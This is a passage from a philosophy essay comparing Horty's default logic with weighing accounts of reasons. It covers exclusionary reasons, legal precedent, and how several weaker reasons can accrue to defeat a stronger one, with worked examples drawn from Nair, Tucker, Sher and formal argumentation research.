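δ₂ = undermines state schools → don't send him
δ₃ = δ₂ does not concern the boy's welfare → Out(δ₂).

The only proper scenario is {δ₁, δ₃}, so Colin ought to send his son. Without the promise, and with no ranking between δ₁ and δ₂, the case would be a tie. The promise excludes δ₂, and an excluded default cannot defeat anything, so Colin doesn't need to rank the two, and the result would be the same even if δ₂ ranked higher.

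The third default is an instance of a general pattern that excludes any default unconnected with the boy's welfare. The pattern needs a limit, because otherwise Colin could use it to exclude the promise itself, since keeping a promise to his wife is also unconnected with the boy's welfare. Raz's distinction between first-order and second-order reasons supplies that limit, as the promise is meant to exclude only first-order reasons.

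Nair and Horty describe an exclusionary reason as an undercutting defeater in the practical domain, but the two seem to work differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, an exclusionary reason stops you from acting on the excluded consideration, but that consideration is still a reason. In the entry's example, you have promised your partner to spend your bonus purely on what is best for your daughter, and then you notice an espresso machine that you would greatly enjoy. Your enjoyment is still a reason to buy the machine. Because your daughter is already very happy and most purchases would make little difference to her, the balance of reasons may strongly favour the machine. Yet the promise may still require you to spend the money on her. In Horty's logic, by contrast, an excluded default is not triggered, so your enjoyment would not be a reason.

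The entry draws a similar contrast for belief. If you see a pink elephant and then learn that someone put a hallucinogen in your coffee, the appearance is no longer evidence of an elephant. But suppose a pilot correctly calculates that she has enough fuel, then learns that at her altitude there is an even chance that she is short of oxygen and reasoning badly. Her calculation still proves that she has enough fuel, even if she shouldn't rely on it. The drug that makes everything look red is like the hallucinogen, while Colin's promise, as Raz understands it, is more like the lack of oxygen.

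A small change to the definitions would bring Horty's logic closer to Raz's view. An excluded default could still count as triggered, as long as it could not be binding or defeat other defaults. Colin's worry about state schools would then remain a reason, and the proper scenarios would not change. So the objection affects which facts Horty counts as reasons, but not his conclusions about what Colin ought to do.

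### Precedents that rank and precedents that exclude

Judges often have to decide whether an earlier case settles how two reasons compare, and Horty has since built a theory of precedent on this idea. In *Young v Hitchens*, an 1844 English case, a fisherman had almost closed his net around some pilchards when a rival rowed up and caught them. The fisherman was earning his living, which was a reason to find for him, but the court found against him because he had never possessed the fish.

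On Horty's theory, the court ranked the lack of possession above the fisherman's livelihood. Later courts must decide consistently with earlier courts' rankings, but they can reach a different result when a new case contains a reason that the earlier court did not consider. Like Nixon's church elder, the court tells others how to rank reasons, but later judges may have to follow its ranking.

Some legal theorists, following Raz, think that a precedent excludes reasons instead of ranking them. On that view, a later judge in a similar dispute may not rely on the plaintiff's livelihood. In their basic forms, the ranking and exclusion models allow the same decisions. But exclusion fits better with how judges describe precedents they follow reluctantly. A judge can still think that livelihood matters more than possession and find for the defendant, because her own ranking doesn't affect the decision.

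The models also differ when courts combine cases. In *Keeble v Hickeringill* (1707), the court found for a man hunting ducks on his own land, although he did not yet possess them. If that case ranks land ownership above lack of possession, and *Young* ranks lack of possession above livelihood, then by transitivity land ownership ranks above livelihood. That ranking could settle a dispute between a landowner and someone earning a living, even though neither court had compared those two reasons. Exclusions don't combine this way. One could use both models, with strictly binding precedents excluding reasons and merely persuasive ones ranking them. A judge with good enough reasons of her own could then depart from a persuasive precedent but not from a binding one.

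### Replies open to Broome

Broome could accept all these examples and still hold that oughts come from weighing. He could say that some facts determine which reasons exist and how weighty they are, and that weighing begins after that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such facts conditions and modifiers. A condition determines whether something is a reason, as when coercion stops a promise from being a reason to keep it. A modifier changes a reason's weight. For instance, you have more reason to help someone if nobody else is around to do it.

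Physical weight also depends on circumstances in this way. Cullity, in *Weighing Reasons*, points out that objects weigh less in space than on Earth, and that you weigh slightly less when the Moon is overhead. Scales still weigh things despite this variation. On this reply, the drug that makes everything look red stops the appearance from being a reason, and Rachael's remark about Eric's eyesight reduces the weight of his testimony.

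The reply also works for the officers example. Suppose the Captain's order has weight 1, the Major's has weight 2, and the Colonel's order reduces the Major's to 0. The Captain's order still has weight 1, so the soldier ought to obey it. Horty's argument against the threshold relied on a ranking in which the Major's order, even after the Colonel cancelled it, stayed above the Captain's. If weights can change with the circumstances, a reason can drop to zero while weaker reasons keep their weight.

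Broome could say that the elder and the official give Nixon evidence about how weighty his reasons are, without changing the weights. Broome's formula is meant to explain what Nixon ought to do, not how he finds that out. This reply is less convincing for precedents, because a court with the authority to rank two reasons seems to change how much they count, not merely report it. But Broome could treat the court's decision as a modifier.

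Raz's account of Colin is harder for Broome to accommodate than Horty's is. If the promise removes the worry about state schools as a reason, Broome can leave that worry out of the weighing. If the worry keeps its full weight, as Raz thinks, the reasons against the school might outweigh those in favour, and Broome's rule would then imply that Colin ought not to send his son there. Broome could deny that there are exclusionary reasons of this kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that several philosophers fault Raz's idea because it can require people to act against the balance of reasons. Alternatively, Broome could say that the promise explains what Colin ought to do without any weighing, since he allows that some oughts have other explanations.

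Even where the reply works, it leaves much of the reasoning to a stage that Broome's formula doesn't describe. In the antidote example, you have to determine whether the drug is still working before you know whether the appearance is a reason. But if two witnesses each tell you that the other is unreliable, you can't assess either one first. Horty's logic gives two proper scenarios, and in each you believe one witness and exclude the other. Broome could answer that the facts about their reliability determine which testimony is a reason, whether or not you can discover them. That may be right about what explains an ought, but it doesn't help someone who has only the testimony. The examples therefore support Horty's original charge that Broome's account is incomplete.

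Broome could instead point to his third qualification, that the way reasons combine may depend on their nature. If their nature includes which other reasons they rank or exclude, Horty's procedure could serve as the function that combines them. Horty's logic would then be one way of filling in Broome's formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly suggests that the logic may be compatible with a standard weighing principle, on which an act is permissible if the reasons for it are not outweighed by the reasons for any alternative.

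The problem is again that a formula this flexible fits almost any theory. Almost the only verdict it would still rule out is that you both ought to do something and ought not to, because the reasons for an act can't both outweigh the reasons against it and be outweighed by them. It could therefore accommodate Horty's disjunctive account of ought, but not his conflict account.

A function this loose would also let odd reasons meet Broome's definition of a pro tanto reason, which defines it by its role. The Colonel's order to ignore the Major helps to explain why the soldier ought to obey the Captain. If that order goes into the function as a consideration on the Captain's side, it counts as a reason to do what the Captain ordered, although the Colonel may not care whether she does it. Broome could avoid this by treating the Colonel's order as a fact about the Major's order that deprives it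 of weight. But this repeats the earlier reply, in which such facts take effect before the weighing starts.

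## How several weaker reasons can defeat a stronger one

Horty's logic handles reasons about other reasons well but is less successful with accrual, in which several reasons combine to support the same conclusion. His book calls this amalgamation. Although Nair and Horty criticise the weighing conception, they regard accrual as the strongest argument that reasons have weights.

In their example, a distant relative has invited Max to a wedding at a difficult time of year, and he would rather not go. He then learns that his two aunts, Olive and Petunia, will be there, and he would enjoy seeing them. Seeing both would be worth the trip, so Max ought to go, even though the inconvenience is a stronger reason than seeing either aunt alone.

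### Three ranked defaults and a fourth

Let I be the inconvenience of the trip, O and P the facts that Olive and Petunia are going, and A Max's attending:

In Horty's default logic, the case has the background facts W = {I, O, P} and the defaults D = {δ₁, δ₂, δ₃}. O and P are each a reason for A (δ₁ = O → A and δ₂ = P → A), while I is a reason against A (δ₃ = I → ¬A). The default δ₃ has higher priority than either of the other two (δ₁ < δ₃ and δ₂ < δ₃).

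All three defaults are triggered. The inconvenience default outranks each aunt's default and has the opposite conclusion, so it defeats both, and nothing defeats it. The only proper scenario is therefore {δ₃}, which wrongly implies that Max ought to stay at home. Adding weights gives the right answer. If the inconvenience has weight 5 and each aunt has weight 3, the inconvenience outweighs either aunt alone but not both together, since their combined weight is 6.

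No adjustment to Horty's definitions would fix this as long as the ranking covers only single reasons. Suppose the trip is worse, and the inconvenience has weight 7. Max should now stay at home even if both aunts are going. But the inconvenience still ranks above Olive and above Petunia, just as before. Since the ranking is the same in both cases but the correct answers are opposite, no rule that uses only the ranking can get both right.

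Adding a fourth default for seeing both aunts, δ₄ = O ∧ P → A, ranked above δ₃, corrects the verdict. It defeats the inconvenience default, and {δ₄} becomes the only proper scenario, as Andersen and Rendsvig confirm for Horty's version. As in the charity case, the defeated default still defeats the defaults for the separate aunts, so the scenario leaves them out, but Max ought to go. If Franklin had listed "Olive", "Petunia" and "both aunts" as three items, he would have counted each aunt twice. Ranked defaults are not added together, so including the combination does not cause double-counting.

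The drawback is that somebody has to rank δ₄ by hand. Its place does not follow from the ranks of δ₁ and δ₂, and if the trip were worse, δ₄ would have to go below δ₃ instead. According to Andersen and Rendsvig, Horty remarks that the extra default only relocates the problem. Five reasons on one side need only five numbers if weights add, but with defaults, each of the 26 combinations of two or more reasons (10 pairs, 10 triples, 5 sets of four and 1 set of five) might need its own rank.

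Nair and Horty report that Pollock treated a combination of two reasons as a new reason, independent of the other two. They find it hard to believe that seeing both aunts has nothing to do with seeing each of them. Nair adds in *How Do Reasons Accrue?* (2016) that there seem to be no cases in which something undercuts two reasons but not their combination, which would be an unexplained coincidence if the combination were independent.

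In Horty's logic, a default that combines several reasons can still be triggered after each of those reasons has been excluded. In one of Nair's examples, you want to know the colour of a bird's feathers. A friend seems to remember from a textbook that they are black. You have two apparent memories that they are white, one from a documentary and one from a travel guide. The friend's memory is better evidence than either of yours, but not better than both together. In Horty's logic you would need a default for your two memories combined, ranked above the friend's. Now suppose you learn that you often misremember colours, and defaults exclude each of your memories as a reason. The combined default is still triggered, because its premise is still true. Unless you remembered to exclude the combination as well, you would conclude that the feathers are white on the strength of two memories you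 had just dismissed.

### A small reason and a tie

Ties raise the same difficulty. In the earlier example, you promised twins separate dinners on the same night. If the first twin lives slightly nearer, that is a small reason to dine with her, and since the promises are otherwise equal, it should decide which promise you keep.

In Horty's logic, a shorter journey to the first twin's dinner doesn't break the tie between the two promises. The default that favors the first dinner because of the shorter journey ranks below both promises, so the promise to the second twin defeats it. The two promises still don't defeat each other, and there are still two proper scenarios, one for each dinner. If the new default is left unranked against the promises, it joins the first promise in one scenario, but the scenario for the second dinner remains proper. In a weighing account, weights of 10 for each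 promise and 1 for the shorter journey break the tie, because the reasons for the first dinner add up to 11 and the reason for the second weighs 10.

However, weighing each reason with a single number breaks too many ties. Slightly better rations should not decide the choice facing Sartre's student, but single numbers would make his two opposing reasons equal, so the rations would decide it. Single numbers therefore break both this tie and the earlier one, while ranks break neither.

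Nair suggests that sets of numbers might help with reasons that cannot be compared. In one version, a side would win only if it won on every acceptable weighting. Every such weighting would give the twins' promises equal weight, so the shorter journey would always decide. For the student, some weightings would put country well ahead and others his mother, so the rations would not settle the choice. This recovers the difference between equal and incomparable reasons, but it needs more than one number for each reason.

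### Reasons that do not add up

The simplest rule of accrual is that two reasons for an act, with strengths m and n, have a combined strength of m + n. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers universally reject this rule. The best-known counterexample, from Horty's 2012 book, is about whether to go for an afternoon run. Heat and rain are each a reason not to run, but heat is easier to bear when it is raining. Together they may therefore be a weaker reason not to run than either alone.

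Representing combined reasons with defaults takes some work. Suppose heat alone and rain alone are each a stronger reason not to run than your need for exercise is a reason to run, but heat and rain together are a weaker one. Adding a default for "heat and rain", ranked below the exercise default, is not enough, because the separate defaults for heat and for rain are still triggered and each still defeats the exercise default. You also need a default that excludes both of them when it is hot and raining. The exercise default is then binding, and you ought to run.

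Reasons that separately support an action can together count against it. In Nair and Horty's medical example, Symptom 1 suggests one disease and Symptom 2 suggests another, and Drug A is appropriate for either disease. Both symptoms together suggest a third disease, for which Drug A is not appropriate. Horty's logic can represent this naturally with a chain of defaults, from symptoms to a disease and from the disease to a decision about the drug. The default from both symptoms to the third disease is the most specific, so it outranks the defaults that lead to the other two. Once you reject those two diagnoses, nothing triggers the defaults in favour of Drug A.

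In Nair's case about belief, John and Bill dislike each other and are rarely found together, and you wonder whether exactly one of them will come to a party. Learning that John will come is a reason to believe that exactly one will, and so is learning that Bill will come, but if both will come, that belief is false. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that only John comes, a 10 per cent chance that only Bill comes and a 1 per cent chance that both do. The probability that exactly one comes is then 20 per cent. It rises to about 91 per cent if you learn only that John is coming, or only that Bill is, and falls to zero if you learn both.

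Here Horty's logic needs no extra default, because the facts contradict the conclusion that exactly one will come, so both defaults are conflicted. This works only when the facts outright contradict the conclusion. Suppose John's presence usually means a quiet party, and so does Bill's, but the two quarrel when they meet. Then the logic again needs a separate default for the pair.

Separate defaults can represent all these cases, but the crucial defaults record a judgement someone has already made. The defaults for heat and for rain don't imply that the combination is milder than either alone, and someone could just as easily have ranked it as worse. No logic could discover that rain makes heat bearable or that two symptoms indicate a third disease, but one might hope for a general account of when reasons strengthen each other and by how much.

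### Restricting addition

Defenders of weights can reply that addition works if it is restricted to certain reasons. Nair distinguishes derivative from non-derivative reasons and conjectures that only non-derivative reasons add up. A derivative reason is a reason because of its relation to some other reason. For example, if you have promised to meet Mark downtown and can only get there by train, you have a reason to take the train, but it derives from your reason to meet Mark.

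This resolves the party example. John's coming is primarily a reason to believe that John will come without Bill, and only derivatively a reason to believe that exactly one will come. Bill's coming primarily supports the conclusion that Bill will come without John. The two reasons support the same final conclusion through incompatible intermediate conclusions, so we have no grounds to expect their strengths to add. Similarly, rain is presumably a derivative reason against running, one that depends on something else, such as the unpleasantness of getting wet.

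Nair acknowledges, however, that the restriction excludes too much. Suppose you can reach a cinema and a restaurant only by crossing a bridge with a $25 toll. The film is a reason of strength 20 to cross and the restaurant is a reason of strength 15, so together they justify the toll, although neither does alone. But both reasons are derivative, since crossing is only a means to the film and the meal. The restricted rule therefore does not apply to the kind of case that made addition attractive, or to Max's case, since attending the wedding is his means to seeing each aunt.

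Nair proposes adding the non-derivative reasons for different acts if you can do those acts together. You can see the film and then eat, so those reasons add, but they wouldn't if the only showing clashed with the only sitting. If one act just makes the other harder, Nair suggests multiplying the strength of the reason for the second act by the probability that you will manage that act given that you do the first. If you have an even chance of reaching the restaurant after the film, the total is 20 + ½ × 15 = 27.5, and you should pay the toll. If the chance is one in five, the total is only 23. The rule is definite, but applying it requires knowing which reasons are non-derivative, and Nair admits that moral theories disagree about that.

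Chris Tucker defends a more guarded rule, Restricted Addition, in *The Weight of Reasons* (2025). Under this rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, reasons add up if they are fundamental, meaning that they do not derive from other reasons, and if they don't overlap. The facts that a shot would cause pain and that it would cause severe pain are overlapping reasons not to shoot someone, so you cannot count both in full. The rule also holds fixed any conditions and modifiers, and it applies only to maximal options, which are fully specified courses of action, such as running a particular route in this afternoon's weather.

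In the case of the run, the fundamental reason against going is how miserable it would be. Heat and rain are not fundamental reasons, because they count against running only by making it unpleasant. Suppose the misery would have weight 6 in heat alone, 5 in rain alone and 3 in both, and the exercise has weight 4. If you simply add the weights for heat and rain, you get 11 against 4, so you should stay home. Under Tucker's rule, you count the misery once, at its weight in the actual combination of heat and rain. That weight is 3, which is less than 4, so you should run.

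That is the right answer, but addition played no part in reaching it. The judgement that the run would have a misery of 3 already includes the interaction between heat and rain, and someone has to make that judgement before the weighing begins. One could defend addition against almost any counterexample by claiming that the reasons in the counterexample are not fundamental. Nair points out that if pleasure were the only fundamental reason, every question about how reasons combine would become a question about amounts of pleasure. But many philosophers are drawn to reasons because they want to allow that several different things matter. Tucker's rule is more useful for Max, provided that the pleasures of seeing Olive and seeing Petunia are separate and do not affect each other.

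### Functions from probability and value

Nair (2021), in *"Adding Up" Reasons*, looks for a rule of combination in the theory of evidence. One standard measure of how strongly evidence E supports a hypothesis H is

strength of E for H = log [Pr(E | H) / Pr(E | ¬H)],

where Pr(E | H) is the probability of E if H is true. The strengths of two pieces of evidence add up exactly as one would wish if the two are independent, both on the assumption that H is true and on the assumption that it is false.

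Suppose the bird's feathers are equally likely to be white or black. Each of your two memories is four times as likely if the feathers are white, while your friend's memory is eight times as likely if they are black. In base-2 logarithms, your memories each have strength 2 for white, and your friend's has strength 3 for black. Your friend's memory outweighs either of yours alone, but together yours outweigh it by 4 to 3, which makes white twice as likely as black. If the travel guide copied the documentary, your memories are not independent, so their strengths can't just be added. A more general formula covers that case by measuring how much the guide supports "white" given the documentary.

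For belief, this is the kind of function Horty found missing from Broome's account. It does not carry over directly to action, because support between propositions is symmetric. If E raises the probability of H, then H raises the probability of E. Reasons for action need not be symmetric. Your promise to help Callie move is a reason to help her, but your helping her is not a reason for having promised.

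One way to avoid this problem is to adopt Kearns and Star's view that a reason for an act is evidence that one ought to do it. The formula then applies to the hypothesis that Max ought to go to the wedding. But suppose Max is certain that he ought to go if and only if both aunts are going. Then, on the assumption that he ought not to go, learning that Olive is going would show that Petunia is not. The two facts are therefore not independent in the required way, and their strengths don't add. The general formula still gives the right verdict, but only because Max already knew what he ought to do in each case. Nair makes the related point that Kearns and Star seem to explain reasons in terms of what one ought to do, which may disappoint those who want to explain what one ought to do in terms of reasons.

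A more promising approach to action uses value as well as probability. Sher (2018), in *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons*, gives a formal model of how weights combine. According to Schwarz's *Sher on the weight of reasons*, the guiding idea is to measure a reason's weight by how much learning it would change the desirability of the act. Suppose that going to the wedding is worth −5 to Max, plus 3 for each aunt who attends, and that staying at home is worth 0. If each aunt independently has an even chance of going, the expected value of attending is −2. Learning that Olive will go raises it to −0.5, so on this measure her attendance has weight 1.5. Learning that both aunts will go raises it from −2 to 1, a gain of 3, so Max should attend.

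This measure also handles overlapping reasons. In Sher's example, a medical treatment would prolong your life by at least one year, and also by at least two. Learning both facts is the same as learning the second, so their combined weight is the weight of the second. A drawback is that a reason's weight depends on what you expected beforehand. Olive's attendance has a weight of 1.5 rather than 3 only because Max already thought she might come.

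If you already have the values and probabilities, you could calculate which act is best without mentioning reasons. Sher shows that you can also start from reasons. According to Nair, if their numerical weights satisfy certain conditions, you can define probabilities and values from them, so that acting on the balance of reasons maximises expected value. Nair proves a comparable result for reasons for belief. So someone who takes reasons as basic can still use probabilities and values.

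Ralph Wedgwood (2022) supports a rule like Tucker's by adapting a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi showed that, under certain assumptions about rational preference, if society is indifferent whenever every individual is, then what is good for society is a weighted sum of what is good for individuals. Wedgwood's version concerns how different values combine to support an act. Nair finds the approach promising but thinks it is naturally read as reducing reasons to values.

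These proposals answer Horty's charge that the weighing account leaves the function unspecified, but they bring back the numbers that Broome had given up. For degrees of belief, there are well-known arguments that a rational person's comparative judgements can justify a numerical scale. For those who take reasons as basic, Nair says, nobody has yet given a similar argument about the strengths of reasons, and the results for belief and for action both assume that such numbers exist. Sher's measure and Wedgwood's theorem are easier for Broome to accept if values are more basic than reasons, since he would rather combine goods than reasons. But the account then depends mainly on the values, and a person choosing between Montreux and Marrakesh still needs numbers for pleasantness and exoticness.

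### Accrual in default logic and formal argumentation

Computer scientists have tried to build accrual into logics like Horty's. Delgrande and Schaub (2004), in *Reasoning with Sets of Defaults in Default Logic*, rank sets of defaults instead of single ones. In their example, a car buyer cares more about a low price than about safety, and more about safety than about power, but prefers safety and power together to a low price. No car has all three. The ranking is

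{power} < {safety} < {low price} < {power, safety}.

Their procedure starts with the highest-ranked set and applies it only if all its members can apply together. The buyer therefore chooses a safe, powerful car. If no car is both safe and powerful, the procedure moves down the ranking, and the buyer chooses a cheap, safe one. The problem has the same structure as Max's wedding. The low price corresponds to the inconvenience, and safety and power correspond to the aunts.

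One advantage of ranking sets over adding a fourth default is that a set cannot apply if one of its members cannot. If you dismiss your memory of the documentary, the combination of your two memories no longer applies either. But the method does not help with heat and rain, because if heat alone ranks above exercise, the procedure applies the heat default before it reaches the weaker set containing both heat and rain. More importantly, Delgrande and Schaub take the ranking of sets as an input rather than deriving the rank of {power, safety} from the ranks of power and safety.

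Research on formal argumentation, the study of which arguments survive attack by others, has followed a similar course. Pollock thought it natural to suppose that arguments accrue but denied that they do. Verheij (1995), in *Accrual of arguments in defeasible argumentation*, disagreed and let groups of arguments defeat other groups. Prakken, in *A Study of Accrual of Arguments, with Applications to Evidential Reasoning* (2005), made accrual an inference step, so that the logic combines arguments for the same conclusion without a separate rule for each combination. Prakken also insisted that a combination can be weaker than its parts, or even support the opposite conclusion. For example, heat and rain may each be a reason not to go running, but some joggers might find running in hot rain pleasant.

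Prakken's *Modelling Accrual of Arguments in ASPIC+* (2019) rebuilt the idea within ASPIC+, a widely used framework for constructing and comparing arguments, to overcome weaknesses in earlier proposals. Prakken's later paper, *Argument Accrual, ASPIC+ and BAFs*, examines whether simpler models, in which arguments support as well as attack each other, represent this kind of accrual correctly. The later paper allows any preference relation between arguments, so the user still has to supply the strength of a combination.

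Nair's 2021 paper points out that the models in this line of work can specify when two reasons together are stronger than either alone, but not when they are enough stronger to defeat a third. Max's case shows why that is difficult, since his ranking of single reasons is the same whether the inconvenience has weight 5 or 7. Numerical weights could fill the gap. Weights of 2 for power, 3 for safety and 4 for a low price would generate the car buyer's whole ranking, because 2 + 3 is more than 4. A default logic that got its ranking this way would have a rule for accrual, but it would also need a justification for the numbers.
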